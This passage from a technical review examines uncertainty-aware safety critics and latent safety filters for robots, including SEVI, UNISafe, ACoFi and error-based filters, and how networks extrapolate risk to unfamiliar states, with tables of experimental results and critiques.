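| SQRL-style critic | 75% / 220 | 61% / 358 | 68% / 35 |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 77% / 234 | 63% / 360 | 66% / 32 |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 81% / 154 | 67% / 310 | 83% / 15 |

With the risk threshold alone, SEVI did about as well as the ordinary critic, so the improvement came from the uncertainty threshold. The risk threshold still helped, though. Across all three tasks, using both thresholds led to 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than using the risk threshold alone and 31.1 per cent fewer than using the uncertainty threshold alone.

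Some of this improvement may simply come from blocking more actions. The risk threshold on the USB task was lenient, at 0.65, so an action with an estimated 60 per cent risk could pass. In a separate comparison on that task, Shithil and Liu added the uncertainty threshold without changing the risk threshold, so the filter could only become stricter. Comparing SEVI with a risk-only filter at a lower threshold, such as 0.4, would show how much of the benefit depends on measuring ignorance.

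The critics were also tested on detecting trajectories that ended in failure, both in familiar conditions and with changes such as new objects, cables or camera angles. On every task, SEVI had the best balance between raising alarms on unsafe trajectories and raising no alarm on safe ones. In the changed USB setting, its average accuracy across safe and unsafe trajectories was 74 per cent, against 64 for a five-member ensemble and 58 for dropout.

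But both of SEVI's alarm rates fell when the USB conditions changed, from 82 to 57 per cent on unsafe trajectories and from 14 to 9 per cent on safe ones. A critic that measured its own ignorance should have raised more alarms in unfamiliar conditions. On the block task, the alarm rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent on safe trajectories but fell from 92 to 73 per cent on unsafe ones.

On the real arm, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per estimate, dropout took 4.2, and the ensemble took 8.2. All three were fast enough, because the arm chose only ten actions per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. The difference in speed would matter more on a machine that reacts faster or has less computing power.

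### Objections to learned uncertainty

Ordinary training can teach a network the risk of an action because the data record which actions failed, but the data don't record how uncertain the network should be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) object to a family of evidential methods for this reason in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*.

Their simplest case is a coin. The learner returns a distribution over the possible probabilities of heads, and training minimises the error averaged over that distribution. If the distribution has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the error is squared, the average for an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 is

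$$(m-y)^2 + v$$

The outcome does not affect the second term, so reducing $v$ to zero always lowers the loss. A learner therefore gets the best possible score by expressing complete certainty, however many tosses it has seen.

One can prevent this by adding a term that pulls the distribution towards a prior. The uncertainty then depends on the prior and the strength of the term. Bengs and colleagues do not think any method can avoid this dependence, because epistemic uncertainty describes the learner, not the world, so it has no true value to check against. Chenreddy and Delage note a similar danger in their own method, where the distribution of estimates can collapse to a single point unless something in the training prevents it.

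The coin argument covers methods that average the loss in this way. It does not apply directly to SEVI's critic, which uses a different loss, but the critic's formulas leave a similar gap because parameters that fit the data equally well can give different epistemic uncertainties. The fit depends on $m$, on $\alpha$ and on the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha = 2$, $\nu = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the combination equals 2 and the epistemic uncertainty is 1. Changing to $\nu = 9$ and $\beta = 1.8$ leaves the combination and the fit unchanged but lowers the uncertainty to 0.2. The USB task's uncertainty threshold of 0.45 would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second.

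The choice between them depends on an extra penalty in the loss, which multiplies the size of the prediction error by $2\nu + \alpha$ and so pushes the evidence down where predictions are wrong. The result depends on the weight the programmer gives this penalty and on prediction errors on the training data, which contains no never-visited states. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, regard the method as a heuristic and propose different formulas for extracting the uncertainty.

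*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports that an evidential network can stop learning from examples in regions where it is very uncertain, because the training signal there can shrink to zero. Those would be the most useful examples for training a risk estimator. The paper adds a term to the loss, which corrected the problem in its experiments.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) cites successful uses of evidential networks in chemistry. Shithil and Liu tested them more directly, training their critic on 20, 100 or 200 failed attempts from one place on the motherboard where the connector gets stuck. On 50 further attempts from the same place, the estimated uncertainty fell consistently as the training data grew. The test doesn't show what the critic returns for a place with no data. The network computes uncertainty in the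 same way as risk, so it extrapolates both to states it has never visited, and its uncertainty estimate can be too low there for the same reasons as its risk estimate.

### Trusting the most pessimistic critics

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use an ensemble of critics to keep a four-legged robot from falling. Each critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps, because a stumble often leads to a fall only several steps later. The training examples are states from simulated runs, labelled by whether a fall followed within that many steps. Four fifths of each batch come from a separate store of unsafe examples, which serves the same purpose as the danger states in Lipton and colleagues' fear model.

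The program averages the highest 40 per cent of its five critics' risk estimates, which means the highest two. For the five risks in the earlier example (0.02, 0.30, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.12), this gives 0.21, between the plain mean of 0.10 and the 0.31 from adding two standard deviations to it. A single high estimate therefore has a large influence on the result but does not determine it alone.

If an action would make the estimated safety fall too fast, a filter changes it by the smallest amount that corrects this. The critics' disagreement enters here a second time, with the opposite effect. It multiplies the correction by

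$$\frac{\|a\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the safety estimate responds to the action, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the critics and $\lambda$ is a constant, set to 1,000. The more the critics disagree, the less the filter changes the action. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the correction shrinks by only 1 per cent when $\|a\|$ is 0.1, but by about half when it is 0.01. This has some logic, since critics that disagree about the danger may also be wrong about which change would reduce it. It does mean that ignorance can weaken the filter's intervention, whereas in SEVI it triggers one.

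Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 robot on flat ground. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions or with pushes twice as strong as in training. The comparison included a standard learner trained under varied conditions and the same learner with a filter that looks only one step ahead. The new system generally succeeded most often, and its advantage over the unfiltered learner was greatest when action errors were frequent. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best overall. With a horizon of one step the filter acted too late, and with 50 steps it became too restrictive. (The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, which does not match.)

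They also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, under strong pushes.

| Measure | Flat ground (new critic / SafeFall) | Uneven ground (new critic / SafeFall) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% / 16.8% | 17.6% / 24.8% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% / 1.6% | 6.1% / 1.3% |
| Warning before a fall, in steps | 30.0 / 12.1 | 24.8 / 16.8 |

The new critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but it raised more false alarms. Both predictors missed more falls on the unfamiliar ground. The new critic's miss rate more than doubled there, although Ju and colleagues report that its critics disagreed more in unfamiliar conditions. The exact rates deserve some caution because the paper also gives an overall accuracy of about 60 per cent for both predictors, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

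It is unclear how much the ensemble contributed. The new critic also differs from SafeFall in its labels and training, and Ju and colleagues don't report a version with a single critic. Much of the longer warning probably comes from the labels, which mark states as unsafe well before the fall.

### Choosing how much ignorance to accept

Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Shithil and Liu chose their thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task, and arrived at variances of 0.56 for the block, 0.64 for the nut and 0.45 for the USB connector. These are on the log-odds scale, which makes them hard to interpret. For an action with an estimated risk of 0.10, a variance of 0.45 means that risks from about 0.03 to 0.30 lie within two standard deviations. The filter blocks any action whose variance exceeds the threshold, however low its estimated risk. Moving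 both thresholds by 20 per cent changed the success rate by less than 9 per cent on every task. Shithil and Liu do not report how it changed the number of unsafe events.

The uncertainty threshold therefore also sets a default, assigning high risk to states that the estimator recognises as unfamiliar. Other unvisited states keep whatever risk the network extrapolates. A very high threshold would disable the protection, and a very low one would hand almost every action to the recovery policy.

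In an ensemble, the same choice appears as the multiplier $k$. For the five critics with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.107, setting $k$ to 0.4 allows the action and setting it to 0.5 blocks it. If $k$ is −1, the estimate drops below zero, and an agent that explores towards low estimated cost, as ORAC does, would be more likely to try the action because the critics disagree about it.

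## Detecting unfamiliar states and switching to a fallback

Detecting an unfamiliar state helps only if the robot then responds sensibly. SEVI switches to a recovery policy based on human demonstrations. Other methods learn the fallback policy inside a world model. They work from camera images, so they can handle failures that are hard to define with a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

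### Computing safety inside a world model

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) describe a method they call a latent safety filter. An encoder network condenses each camera image into a latent state, which is a list of numbers (544 in one of their tests). A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and running it repeatedly produces an imagined sequence of events. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure.

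The margin describes only the present. If a robot yanks up the bottom of the bag, the sweets may still be inside for a moment even though no action can keep them there. To recognise such moments, the filter computes a safety value $V(z)$ that also accounts for future states. As in V-OCBF, this value is the lower of the present margin and the value of the best next state. V-OCBF learns only from recorded actions, whereas a world model can predict the next state for any action. If the present margin is 0.8 and even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.3, then $V$ is −0.3 and the robot is bound to fail.

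The task policy stays in control as long as the value $V$ of the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise, the filter switches to a fallback policy trained in imagination to keep $V$ as high as possible. The filter cut safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with an imitation-learned policy running without it. On a real robot arm, it kept a human operator from spilling sweets, even from bags whose colours were missing from the training data.

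Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed value would give an assurance only with respect to the data behind the world model and the classifier. In their car test, they started every imagined sequence from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the data.

### How an unseen hazard comes to look safe

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. No car in the training data ever enters the rectangle. When the world model imagines a drive into it, the car vanishes from the rectangle and reappears in a safe place. The imagined drive seems to end well, so the filter rates the action as safe.

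This low default comes from the world model. The safety value may be right for the place where the imagined car reappears, but a real car would still be in the rectangle. World models of this kind tend to produce familiar-looking predictions even from unfamiliar inputs, so if most familiar states are safe, an unseen hazard will often seem to lead somewhere safe. The fallback policy learns from the same imagined drives, so it could learn to steer into the hazard to escape danger.

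### Counting uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats a prediction the model is unsure of as a failure. It works as follows.

1. The program trains an ensemble of extra networks on the recorded data, ten for the car and five for a robot arm. Each predicts the next latent state from the present one and the action, and also estimates how much random noise to expect.
2. It measures how much the networks disagree beyond the noise they expect. This is the uncertainty $u$.
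3. It sets a threshold $\varepsilon$ for $u$ from held-out runs.
4. It replaces the margin with $\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the new margin is negative, however safe the state looks to the classifier.
5. It trains the safety value and the fallback policy in imagination with the new margin.

Because the safety value accounts for future states, the filter can turn the robot back before it reaches the unfamiliar region. Eisele and colleagues' Dyna-SAuR also counts high uncertainty as failure, but it keeps collecting data, whereas UNISafe learns from a fixed set of recordings.

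The uncertainty in step 2 is a difference between two entropies, which measure how spread out a prediction is:

$$u = H(\text{average of the predictions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

Suppose two networks predict the same quantity, one with a mean of 0 and the other with a mean of 4. If both predict noise with a standard deviation of 1, their predictions barely overlap and $u$ is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If both predict a standard deviation of 4, the predictions largely overlap and $u$ is only 0.12. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a detector based on it would flag a noisy but well-understood event as unfamiliar.

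The networks evaluate transitions (a state together with an action) because a state alone can be misleading. After the imagined car jumps out of the rectangle, its new position looks ordinary even though the jump was strange.

### A limit on false alarms

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out data so that a stated error rate holds for new data of the same kind. For the car, Seo and colleagues held out 500 familiar drives and found, for each one, the level of uncertainty that 95 per cent of its steps stayed below. They used the 476th lowest of these 500 levels as the threshold. A new drive of the same kind has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping 95 per cent of its steps below that threshold.

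This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not apply to the detection of unfamiliar cases, because the calibration data contain none. A detector that returned random numbers regardless of its input could pass the same calibration, and it would then flag at most about 5 per cent of the car's steps, both on familiar ground and inside the purple rectangle.

Seo and colleagues argue that any transition above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar because such transitions are rare in familiar data, but reliability also depends on how often the robot meets something unfamiliar. If one step in a thousand is unfamiliar and the detector catches every one, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent produces about 50 false alarms for each real one.

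The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. For a task with a real tower of Jenga blocks, they had only 30 calibration runs and aimed to cover 90 per cent of new runs. The formula in their appendix gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for the true coverage across calibration sets of that size.

A small change in the threshold can greatly affect a filter's accuracy. In one car test, the calibrated filter caught 95 per cent of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced that share to 43 per cent, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states rated safe from 93 to 85 per cent. The calibrated value worked well, but the guarantee would also have held at the higher threshold.

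### How well UNISafe worked

That car test was the hardest for the detectors, because none of the 1,000 safe drives used for training entered the failure region. Seo and colleagues compared several ways of measuring unfamiliarity. The middle column of the table gives the true negative rate, the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as unsafe. The last column gives the share of test drives that stayed safe when the fallback policy was in control.

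| Detector | Safe states rated safe | Unsafe states rated unsafe | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe's disagreement measure | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Variance of the networks' guesses | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Largest noise any network expects | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Density of state and action | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Density of state alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

The density detectors estimate how common an input is in the training data. The one given only the state missed almost half of the unsafe states, probably because imagined states resemble the training data even when they follow an impossible jump. Adding the action to the input made the detector much better at recognising unsafe states, but helped less with keeping the car out of them.

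Another car test used training data from 1,000 expert drives, which all avoided a central obstacle, and added varying numbers of random drives, some of which hit it. With no random drives, the ordinary latent filter's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 84 per cent. With 500 random drives, both reached 97 per cent. Measuring uncertainty therefore helped most when the data covered failures poorly, and the benefit disappeared once there were enough random drives.

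The obstacle test also needed a manual correction. UNISafe would have treated everything outside the training area as a failure because it was unfamiliar, although it was harmless. Seo and colleagues used the simulator's record of the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. They could do this because they already knew the outside was safe, which a real robot in an unfamiliar place would have to find out.

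In a simulated block-plucking task, much like the three-block task in SEVI's tests, Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Conservative penalty, no uncertainty estimate | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
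| UNISafe with a density model | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |
| UNISafe with variance of guesses | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

Compared with the ordinary latent filter, UNISafe reduced the failure rate from 0.30 to 0.20 but raised the rate of unfinished runs from 0.01 to 0.08. Success rose by only four points, so most of the avoided failures became runs that timed out. The version that used the variance of the guesses had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The conservative penalty, which raises the estimated risk of unseen actions during training, did worse than the ordinary filter.

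The results also depended on the policy being filtered. When the policy had learned from 200 safe demonstrations, the arm failed in 44 per cent of runs without a filter and in 51 per cent with the ordinary latent filter, so a filter that is wrong about unfamiliar states can be worse than none. UNISafe reduced failures to 15 per cent, and 28 per cent of runs were unfinished.

On the real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the Jenga tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82 per cent of replays with the ordinary filter and 8 per cent with UNISafe. Because every recorded sequence had ended in failure, this test measures how well UNISafe catches dangerous actions but not how often it interrupts safe play.

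### Density models and other alarms

A density model can also restrict a robot's actions directly, by forbidding any action whose density falls below a threshold. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an action can pass this filter and still force the robot into unfamiliar states later. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Action A has a density of 0.4 but leads to a state where every available action has a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.2, and so does every action that follows. The filter allows both, but a robot that takes A can no longer avoid unfamiliar states. Checking a fixed number of steps ahead does not solve the problem, because for any number, Kang and colleagues can construct data on which the robot reaches unfamiliar states just after the last step it checked.

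Their solution is to judge each action by the least familiar point that the robot will have to pass through if it does its best from then on:

$$G(s,a) = \min_{\text{later actions}}\ \max_{t}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the density, so $-\log P$ is large where data are scarce. The threshold of 0.1 becomes 2.3. Action A scores 4.6, so the filter blocks it, while action B scores 1.6 and passes. The calculation is similar to the one for the latent filter's safety value, but it uses familiarity instead of safety. UNISafe in effect combines the two.

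The function $G$ also needs a default for unseen actions, because the network that estimates it learns from the same limited data and may rate them as familiar. Kang and colleagues added a conservative penalty to its training to counter this. They also note that being close to the data doesn't guarantee a model's predictions are accurate.

In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop to a target. With a loose threshold it fell over, and with a moderate one it reached the target. With a strict threshold it stayed in familiar states by standing still, so it never reached the target.

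Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed FAIL-Detect, an alarm for robots that learn by imitation and so are trained mostly on successful runs. It condenses the robot's observations into a single score. The best version uses a network that learns to turn familiar observations into standard random noise, so that an unfamiliar observation becomes noise of an improbable size. Another version trains a network on successful runs to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network. Its error serves as the score, because it copies poorly on inputs unlike those runs.

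FAIL-Detect's threshold changes during a task, since a score that is normal while the robot reaches for a towel may be unusual while it folds the towel. The calibration uses only successful runs, so again it limits false alarms without guaranteeing any detections. In simulation and on real robots, FAIL-Detect found failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods. But unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure. A real robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded at folding a crumpled towel with a blue spatula next to it, although its training data included neither crumpled towels nor the spatula.

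Successful runs alone may also not be enough to train a filter. When Seo and colleagues trained a latent filter only on successful block-plucking runs, the arm failed 28 per cent of the time, barely less than with the ordinary filter. But this filter had half as many runs to learn from, which may partly explain the result.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) checks for unfamiliar conditions before the robot is deployed. The method trains several critics in a simulator and pushes them to disagree about data from altered versions of the simulator, for example with different physical properties. The critics then evaluate a small set of recordings from the real setting. If they disagree too much, the policy gets more training under a wider range of simulated conditions, and the check is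 repeated.

Danesh and colleagues argue that a change in the environment changes the correct value estimates, and that the ensemble's disagreement will reliably detect this change. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since critics trained on the same data can agree on a wrong value.

### Back away, stop or ask a person

UNISafe first responds to an alarm by backing away, using the fallback policy it learned in imagination. This policy relies on the same world model and can be wrong in the same places. Seo and colleagues therefore propose a second check, in which the robot halts and asks a person for help if the fallback action is also too uncertain.

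The Jenga experiment tested this by changing what the cameras saw. When the target block had a new colour, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot halted. Halting works for an arm that can hold still, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe way to stop.

Xu and colleagues mention a robot planner, built on a language model, that asks for human help at an earlier stage. It uses conformal calibration to produce a set of plausible actions and asks for help if the set is ambiguous. This works if the robot has time to wait. A robot about to tip over a vase probably doesn't, so its alarm has to come early enough for the fallback policy to act without human help.

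All of this depends on detecting the unfamiliar state. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it operates. They also acknowledge that low uncertainty doesn't mean a prediction is right.

### When imagined events drift back to the familiar

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether low uncertainty goes with small errors. They studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated tasks, such as running and balancing a pole. They trained five models per task and picked the ten most familiar and the ten least familiar starting states for each. From each state, the model predicted ten sequences of 50 steps. They then ran the same actions in a simulator to see where the robot's body would really have been.

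The error in the imagined body positions grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but the uncertainty did not. It stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions move towards familiar regions of latent space. The ensemble's predictions agree in those regions, even though the real robot is in a different state.

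A model that predicts body measurements directly, instead of working from images, behaved differently. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and the ensemble's uncertainty rose with the error, so the uncertainty was a useful warning. Earlier methods relied on this pattern and assumed it would carry over to image-based models.

The image-based models also predicted more reward than the simulator gave, apparently because the trained robot did well in the familiar regions. Berger and colleagues didn't measure risk, but a model whose predictions drift towards mostly safe regions should underestimate risk for the same reason. The car that jumped out of the purple rectangle looks like an extreme case of this.

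UNISafe has some protection against the effect. Its safety value depends on the worst step of an imagined sequence, so one very uncertain step marks the whole sequence as unsafe, even if the uncertainty falls afterwards. This requires disagreement to be informative about single steps, and Berger and colleagues found that it still is. The protection is weaker if the imagined sequence goes wrong gradually, with no single step above the threshold. UNISafe's imagined sequences ran for up to 20 steps with the car and 30 with the arm, long enough for small errors to build up.

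When the model could use real observations to correct its latent state after each step, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate and errors from unfamiliar starts shrank. An operating robot receives such observations all the time, and some newer filters use them to check the model.

### Checking predictions against what happens

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold while the robot is running. They consider UNISafe too conservative because it keeps the robot out of unseen regions even if these are harmless. Their method, ACoFi, rates the safety of an action, then recalculates the rating one step later using the new image. If the second rating is lower, the first was too optimistic. ACoFi records these shortfalls and raises its threshold by an amount $q$ large enough to cover most of them.

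The share of shortfalls that $q$ has to cover depends on recent experience. A miss is a shortfall larger than $q$, and the target miss rate in the paper's settings is 0.2. The program lowers the allowed rate by 0.04 after each miss and raises it by 0.01 after each step without one. If the rate starts at 0.2, five misses in a row bring it to zero, and the fallback policy takes over.

In the long run, misses occur on at most about 20 per cent of steps, and after 600 steps the actual rate is within 3 percentage points of the target. But a miss is a disagreement between two ratings from the same learned critic, so the guarantee covers the critic's consistency and not the robot's safety.

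Huriot and colleagues also used the critic to measure their results, counting a step as unsafe if its learned safety value was too low. In a simulated task where a car had to reach goals among obstacles, a filter with a fixed threshold had 140 unsafe steps out of 1,000, while ACoFi's strictest setting had 20. The car reached 5.92 goals per run with no filter, 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi, so most of the drop in goals reached came from using any filter at all.

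Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, devised a test that both ACoFi and UNISafe fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. The car's positions, headings and actions resembled the training data, and only their consequences had changed. The networks had all learned the same consequences, so they made the same wrong prediction.

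ACoFi did no better. Its shortfall stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic's second rating was no lower than its first. The critic had learned from the same world model, so its ratings could be consistent but wrong.

Cao and Bansal's own method measures the world model's error directly. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$ before the new image arrives, and the encoder then infers a latent state $z_t$ with the help of that image. The gap between them,

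$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$$

shows how wrong the model has just been. The filter then assumes that the next prediction may be wrong by a similar amount. It searches all latent states within a radius $r$ of that prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds:

$$\bar V = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\| \le r} V(z)$$

The radius grows and shrinks with recent errors, much as ACoFi's threshold does, up to a maximum set on calibration runs. At the start, when there are no recent errors, the filter uses the maximum. In the slippery zone, the gap rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

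Cao and Bansal simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disrupted the world model by changing the length of its time steps or giving it old images. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but many of its runs never finished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and switching to the fallback policy, which could not get the arm back to familiar states. The new method had the highest success rate, with far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter. It also left more runs unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

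In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions and replayed them all with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the throws that would otherwise have failed.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the new method and UNISafe still rescued many throws. The ordinary latent filter and ACoFi rescued few.
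- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new method still rescued many throws. The best of the others rescued half as many.

UNISafe didn't stall on the hardware, but the tests replayed fixed sequences of actions, so it had little opportunity to. The new method took about 40 milliseconds per step and the others took 17 or 18, all within the arm's 67-millisecond limit.

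The theorem behind the method gives only a weak guarantee at these settings. With a probability of at least 75 per cent, the gap exceeds the radius on at most 45 per cent of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time. The theorem also assumes that the new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once a filter starts to intervene.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. The gap appears only after a prediction has turned out wrong. If the radius has shrunk after many accurate predictions and the slippery zone begins one step before an obstacle, the car may hit the obstacle before the filter has any error to react to. The method is better suited to failures that build up over several steps, such as a tilting vase, than to sudden ones.

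*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) presents LUCID, a method that trains the safety filter against the worst disturbance within a calibrated range, so that caution doesn't depend on an error occurring first. In the paper's tests, this improved safety compared with filters that account only for outcomes to which the world model assigns high probability. The range still has to include the disturbances the robot will meet.

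Even a direct check of predictions can miss a danger that the encoder doesn't record. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent state, and the filter must then treat them alike. If an encoder doesn't record how full a cup is, the predicted and inferred states can match perfectly while the cup overflows.

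## Whether a chosen default survives training

Those who argue for low or high defaults assume that a designer can choose one. This is true for a table, but a network uses the same weights for visited and unvisited states, so every training step can change the default the designer set.

### An initial value that fades

A network's initial output is easy to set. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to every output, so a large bias gives a large output everywhere. Rashid and colleagues set the starting bias to 3 in ten networks that each took a single number between −2 and 2 as input, then trained them on a handful of points. Away from those points, the networks did not keep their high starting values, and their outputs differed greatly from one network to the next.

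A risk network would probably lose a high default during training too. If the network ends in a sigmoid, an output bias of 3 gives every state a starting risk of about 0.95. When nearly all the training examples are safe, lowering that bias quickly reduces the error, but it also lowers the estimate for unvisited states.

How much this matters depends on the task. Rashid and colleagues tried a raised bias on agents that had to find a distant reward. It helped a lot in a simple chain of 100 states but had very little effect in a maze presented as an image, where the agent never found the goal. They also tested an earlier method in which a second network tracks how unfamiliar each action is, starting at 1 for every action. That network's outputs soon fell towards zero even for actions the agent had not tried, so a learned measure of unfamiliarity can fade just as a learned value can.

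### Keeping the default outside the network

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to let the network return whatever it likes for untried actions and add a separate term that depends only on a count:

$$Q^+(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

Here $Q$ is the network's estimate of future reward, and $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. The constant $C$ sets the size of the bonus for an untried action, and $M$ sets how fast the bonus shrinks as $N$ grows. If $C$ is at least as large as the highest possible total reward and the network's estimate isn't negative, then the estimate plus the bonus for an untried action is at least as high as any total reward the action could lead to. Training the network cannot remove this bonus, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

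The agent uses $Q^+$ both to choose actions and to estimate the value of the next state in its training targets, so it also learns to return to states where it still has actions to try. The more common method, adding a bonus to the rewards, raises the estimates only for actions the agent has already tried. In the maze, the agent found the goal with the count term but not with the reward bonus alone.

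For rewards, the term produces optimism. Added to a risk estimate $\hat\rho$, it produces a high default:

$$\hat\rho^+(s,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \hat\rho(s,a) + \frac{1}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}\right\}$$

An untried action now has a risk of 1 whatever the network outputs. Subtracting the term instead, with a floor at 0, would give a low default, similar to the lower confidence bound that Efroni and colleagues use for costs.

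Suppose the network's own estimate stays at 0.02 and the threshold is 0.15. With $M = 2$, the action passes after two supervised trials, because $0.02 + 1/9$ is about 0.13. With $M = 1$ it needs seven trials, and with $M = 0.5$ it needs 59.

This lets a designer choose the default, but only for states that the counting scheme treats as new. Since a robot's states almost never repeat exactly, the program has to group similar ones and count visits to each group. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Rashid and colleagues counted visits to shrunken versions of the screen image, which worked well for exploring rooms. But if shrinking a car's camera images removes the shine of ice, an icy road will get the same count as a dry one, and the extra term will be close to zero the first time the car drives on ice.

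### Towards the average of the training data

Most risk networks have no such term, so their default is whatever training leaves behind. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern in it. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach a constant, and this constant is close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input:

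$$f^* = \arg\min_f\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With squared error, the best constant is the average label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the share of each class in the data.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, images of skin lesions and Amazon reviews. They then gave each network altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as sketches of objects it had been trained to recognize in photographs, or reviews by customers who weren't in the training data. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell the two apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.

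Some of the networks predicted a spread as well as an average, and their predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, as it would if the outputs were moving toward the best constant guess. So unfamiliar inputs don't just make all outputs smaller.

Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a bias. After training, the weights respond strongly to the few directions that familiar inputs use. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the later layers return when the incoming signal is zero, and it closely matched the best constant guess.

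They also prove a version of this for a simplified type of network, in which the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the two classes. This bias approximates the best constant if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

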